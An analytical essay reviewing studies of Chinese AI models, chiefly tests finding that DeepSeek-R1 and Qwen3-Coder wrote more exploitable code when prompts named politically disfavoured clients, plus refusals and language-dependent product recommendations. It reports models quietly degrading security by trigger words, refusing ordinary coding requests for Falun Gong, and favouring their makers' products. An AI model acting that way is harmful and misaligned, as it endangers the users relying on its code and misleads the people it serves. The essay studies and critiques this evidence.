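OpenAI's most recent image model was among those that did this, so the wording doesn't prove there is a Chinese filter. The international standard for country codes lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China", and many website drop-down menus copy that entry. A model could pick up the phrase from there even if nobody at its developer had a view on Taiwan's status, though the cause probably won't matter to the customer in Taipei who receives the table.

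### DeepSeek-R1 and code for sensitive customers

A political lean would do more practical damage if it made software less secure. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes the first of three tests of this possibility. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights so that the filters on DeepSeek's own service wouldn't affect the results.

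The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In a system prompt, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and in most versions they added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task with each of the 121 prompt versions, including the plain one, five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another model then rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Checked against an analyst's own ratings of 85 answers, the rating model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

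R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, a respectable result for a model of its age. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers collected 250 answers for each version of the system prompt, and a difference of at least 8.2 percentage points between two groups of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But they tried 120 additions to the prompt, and about six should pass the usual 5% threshold even if none had any real effect. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the words that made the code worse were the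 ones a censor would pick, which the researchers could have predicted. A separate figure for the Islamic State, which was also on their list, would have helped show whether R1 writes worse code for any customer it associates with danger.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur group and included several of the triggers they had identified. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form, a database and an administrators' page, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. The researchers got severe flaws every time they repeated the request, and 35% of the sites had weak password protection or none. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. Because the researchers chose the triggers for their effect, this example shows how bad the code can get but provides little evidence of how often such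 flaws occur.

The refusals are easier to interpret, and they are at least visible to the developer. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive, focused on the technical side, and included a detailed plan with pieces of code. Its final answer was then, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." There was no outside filter, so the reversal must come from the weights.

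CrowdStrike got similar and often more extreme results from DeepSeek's 70B distilled model. The R1 samples used to train that model included a lot of code, so they could plausibly have passed on a habit that affects code. Comparing the model with the original Llama on the same tasks would show whether distillation was responsible, but CrowdStrike does not name the Western models it tested, so it is unclear whether Llama was among them.

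### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

*What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a broader test that Booz Allen, a contractor for the American military and civilian agencies, ran in May 2026. The test compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher when the system prompt described the customer as a US federal agency than when the prompt didn't mention the customer. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, while Kimi's stayed flat and Claude's fell by 18%.

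The range among the Chinese models is hard to explain by nationality, since all four companies work under the same rules. The figure for Qwen3-Coder may also rest on few samples. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because models refused so often, according to its *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)*. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, the scored runs come to seven or eight per combination. Refusals also remove some requests from the comparison, and those that remain may not be typical.

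Booz Allen wrote requests in pairs to find out whether models were refusing the American government or protecting China. For example, one request asked for a tool to detect a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, and the other asked for a tool to detect a Russian one. The design is sound, but Booz Allen reported the results less carefully. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version in all cases and accepted the Russian one. In the accompanying chart, however, no model's average refusal rate on China-related tasks is above 80%, which fits a strong tendency rather than an absolute rule.

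Booz Allen wants the government to ban these models from federal systems and critical infrastructure. It also advertises its ability to evaluate foreign models, so it would gain work from the policy it recommends.

### The same application for different clients

The most careful of the three tests measures security by trying to break into the software the model writes. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the client in the system prompt changed between runs.

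The model built 190 applications each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong pro-democracy group. For a neutral comparison, it built 190 with no client named and 190 for a local football fan club. The task came from BaxBench, an open benchmark that runs each application and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted an application as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than a model's opinion of the code, because a successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability.

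*Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that attackers could break into 70% of the applications for the American contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. The usual flaw in the Hong Kong group's applications was a missing ownership check. The service confirmed that a user had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user, so any user could read everyone else's secrets. Almost 47% of the Hong Kong group's applications leaked secrets this way, compared with about 37% of those for the neutral clients.

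Telling the model to follow good security practice did not eliminate the gap. When the model had that instruction, attackers broke into 74% of the American contractor's applications and 59% of the neutral clients', in smaller samples of 70 and 140.

A simple test of the main result divides the gap by its standard error, using the overall share of hackable applications, 64.5%:

*z* = (0.70 − 0.59) / √(0.645 × 0.355 × 2/190) ≈ 2.2.

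A gap this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the client made no difference. The same calculation gives roughly 2% for the Hong Kong result and 3% for the one with the security instruction. All three results fall below the usual 5% threshold, but none falls below the 1.7% threshold that the simplest correction for three tests requires.

The three headline results also differ in what they compare and measure. One compares the American client with the Chinese client, another compares the Hong Kong group with neutral clients, and the measure switches from break-ins to leaks and back. That leaves some room for picking the most striking comparisons. A repeat with the comparisons fixed in advance would be needed to settle the matter. Antipov reports that an independent check has already cast doubt on the original finding.

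Qwen3-Coder's code was often insecure, whichever client it was written for. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even in the best case the code failed more than half the time, so anyone using it would need other safeguards. A Chinese company that chose the model expecting favourable treatment would still receive an application that attackers could break into 59% of the time.

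Scanning the code may not be enough to catch these flaws either. Hirundo ran 1,840 of the applications through Semgrep, a tool that scans code for known patterns of error, using a set of rules from Meta. The scanner flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144. A missing ownership check is hard to find by scanning because every line that is present looks correct. Other rules might have caught more, but a developer who relies on scanning alone could miss most of the exploitable flaws.

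### What changed in the modified model

Hirundo then edited the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the experiment. The company reports that it used no programming tasks or client descriptions for the edit.

| Measure | Clients compared | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US contractor, Chinese contractor | 70%, 59% | 56%, 55% |
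| Leaks users' secrets | Hong Kong group, neutral | 47%, 37% | 26%, 30% |
| Hackable, with a security instruction | US contractor, neutral | 74%, 59% | 49%, 48% |

The share of answers that Hirundo classed as censored, propagandistic or biased towards China fell from 46.6% to 4% on its own list of 500 prompts about subjects sensitive in China. Luria concludes that the security gap was in the weights and that removing the political alignment closed the gap.

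The first half of that conclusion is sound, because Hirundo ran the weights itself and so no service filter could have caused the difference. It is less novel than Luria presents it, since CrowdStrike had run R1's weights itself a year earlier.

The second half needs more support. In the first row of the table, the gap shrank from 11 points to 1. The standard error of that 10-point change is about 7 points, and a change at least as large would occur by chance roughly 16% of the time. The security-instruction row gives nearly the same result. The change for the Hong Kong group is more convincing, since one at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

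The edit also improved the code for politically neutral clients. Leaks in their applications fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction, the share of their applications that could be hacked fell from 59% to 48%. There is no obvious reason why removing a political slant would make a football club's website safer. The retraining may have changed how the model writes code in general, and that change may have narrowed the gap between clients. Casademunt and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when further training on ordinary chat made censored models more truthful. Hirundo could test this by applying the same procedure to something unrelated, such as the model's taste in poetry, and measuring the gap again.

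Hirundo has a commercial interest in this result, but it has published the modified weights, so other researchers can at least run the attacks themselves.

### Why the code studies do not show intent

Luria's comparison to a "sleeper agent", AI safety researchers' term for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, fits the behaviour poorly. A saboteur would want to write secure code for friends and reliably insecure code for enemies, but Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable applications most of the time for both. The difference was 11 points on average, so most of the American contractor's flawed applications would probably have been flawed for anyone.

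CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its researchers suggest emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour produces bad behaviour elsewhere. If post-training taught R1 to respond negatively to the words "Falun Gong", the model may have linked those words with doing badly in general, and would then write worse code when a request contained them. The flaw would be a side effect of a political filter. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to establish the cause. Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

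Other possible explanations don't involve political training. Public code for a small campaign group may be less polished than code for a bank, and a model trained on both could imitate the difference. Mentioning a sensitive subject might also distract a model from the task, as irrelevant details often do. Neither explanation easily accounts for the different results for two defence contractors, but Hirundo tested only one model on one task, with one phrase for each country. Another phrase, such as "a contractor for the Pentagon", might have widened or closed the gap.

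Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as a training set that pairs American clients with flawed code, or an employee's account of one. Testing several American models with the same clients would also help. The one American model Booz Allen tested wrote safer code for a federal agency, but nobody has reported how American models treat a Russian or Iranian contractor. CrowdStrike expects that other models may have their own trigger words.

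A buyer can act on the results without first settling whether the effect was intended. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks leave out the client's name. A company could have the model do the same job twice, once under the company's real name and once under an invented one, then attack both results to look for security flaws.

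### Which tools a model recommends in English and Chinese

Coding agents also decide which products a new application will depend on. In July 2026, Ong and Vikati tested whether that choice changes with the language of the question (*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*). They wrote 60 questions about developer tools, such as which service to use for maps, payments or text messages, and asked each in English and in Simplified Chinese. Every category had a serious Chinese competitor. No question named a company, and only one, about expanding to Asia, named a place.

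The two researchers who run the company Amplifying collected 1,860 answers from Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Each model worked on five sample projects inside its own maker's coding agent, and all the requests came from American internet addresses.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a domestic Chinese supplier, asked in English | 1% | 1% | 2.7% |
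| Recommended a domestic Chinese supplier, asked in Chinese | 23.9% | 32.5% | 49.3% |
| Gave separate advice for users in China and abroad, asked in English | 2% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Gave separate advice for users in China and abroad, asked in Chinese | 28.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Top choice differed between the two languages | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top choice differed between two identical runs | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

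In English, the two Chinese models recommended Western products about as often as Claude did. When recommending a language model, Kimi most often suggested Claude, a competitor's product. A simple bias toward Chinese industry would not explain these results.

All three models' answers changed in Chinese, and the reasons given were mostly practical. GLM-5.2's answers included a warning that developers can't use Google Maps directly inside China. Kimi's answers described Claude and OpenAI's models as good, but hard to reach and pay for from there. The pattern across categories supports these reasons. Chinese suppliers received 54% to 56% of the recommendations for text messages and notifications, where foreign services often don't work in China, but none for search software. The American company Vercel remained the top choice for hosting in both languages.

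A difference between answers in two languages need not be political. A good adviser would also recommend Alipay to someone opening a shop in Chengdu. But the models had to infer the user's location from language alone, which is unreliable. A Chinese-speaking developer in Vancouver who builds an application for Canadians gains nothing from a mapping service that works best in China. A simple check would be to ask in Chinese and state that all the users live in Canada. If the models then stopped recommending Chinese suppliers, practicality would be the better explanation.

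Politics still affects recommendations indirectly. American models are hard to use in China partly because, as Booz Allen notes, the Chinese regulator has approved none of them. A recommendation to use DeepSeek in China can be sound advice and also a consequence of the country's rules on AI content.

The strongest favouritism in the test was commercial. When asked which language model to build on, Claude Code, the American agent, chose Anthropic in all 60 answers, in both languages. Kimi and GLM never put their own makers first in English but did so in about half of their Chinese answers. DeepSeek, which competes with both, appeared in 80% of Kimi's Chinese answers and 72% of GLM's. The makers' agents come with system prompts that outsiders cannot see, so the preference may come from the product rather than the model. Running all three models in one neutral harness would separate the two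 effects.

Ong and Vikati checked whether longer answers alone explained the shift. Chinese answers named 2.1 main products on average, compared with 1.5 in English, which gives a Chinese supplier more chances to appear. Western products still made up 63% to 76% of the recommendations in Chinese, so Chinese suppliers mostly appeared alongside them rather than replacing them. The figures for single categories come from only 10 to 30 answers per model and language, and the researchers translated the questions themselves without native speakers. Amplifying shows software vendors how often coding agents recommend them, so it benefits if vendors believe these recommendations matter.

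### Products and the people who use them

Several of the models in these tests are already used in well-known products. Besides Airbnb, Luria lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey, which have both built models on Moonshot's Kimi. Thomson Reuters has an in-house model descended from Qwen, and DoorDash uses Kimi for code. Committees of the US House of Representatives are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models. Luria's list includes no example of a filter reaching a customer of any of these companies, and a lawyer who asks Harvey about a lease is unlikely to encounter one.

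Someone who uses a Chinese chatbot directly is much more exposed. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao on false claims that Beijing promotes. Across English and Mandarin, the five chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, chose claims it knew were already circulating, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations. Like Ko's test, the audit mixes facts, such as whether Taiwan has a president, with the disputed question of Taiwan's status. The models have changed a good deal since July 2025.

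Far fewer researchers have studied whether such answers change what people believe. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which five turns of conversation moved undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points, a sizeable effect for a short chat. The effect on a whole electorate would be smaller. If one voter in ten were undecided and all of them had such a conversation, overall preferences would shift by about 0.4 points, or less if the effect faded before election day.

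The result may not apply to the filters in Chinese models. The effect could be weaker, because undecided voters are open to persuasion about a choice they are about to make, while someone who asks for a caption or a table of offices isn't weighing an argument. It could also be stronger on subjects the user knows nothing about, such as the career of a jailed Chinese lawyer, because the chatbot's account may be the only one the user reads.

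How much a slanted answer influences people may depend largely on whether they notice the slant. In the Stanford study that Harrison describes, users saw a political lean in models' answers and trusted neutral ones more, so an obvious slant may be less persuasive. Huang and colleagues argue that a fluent answer hides its lean better than a refusal does. If they are right, the move from refusing to reframing has made Chinese models more persuasive as well as more helpful. Researchers could now test this directly because several companies have published altered versions of Chinese models alongside the originals. They could randomly assign people to one version or the other, have them research an unfamiliar subject, and ask what they believe the same day and a month later.
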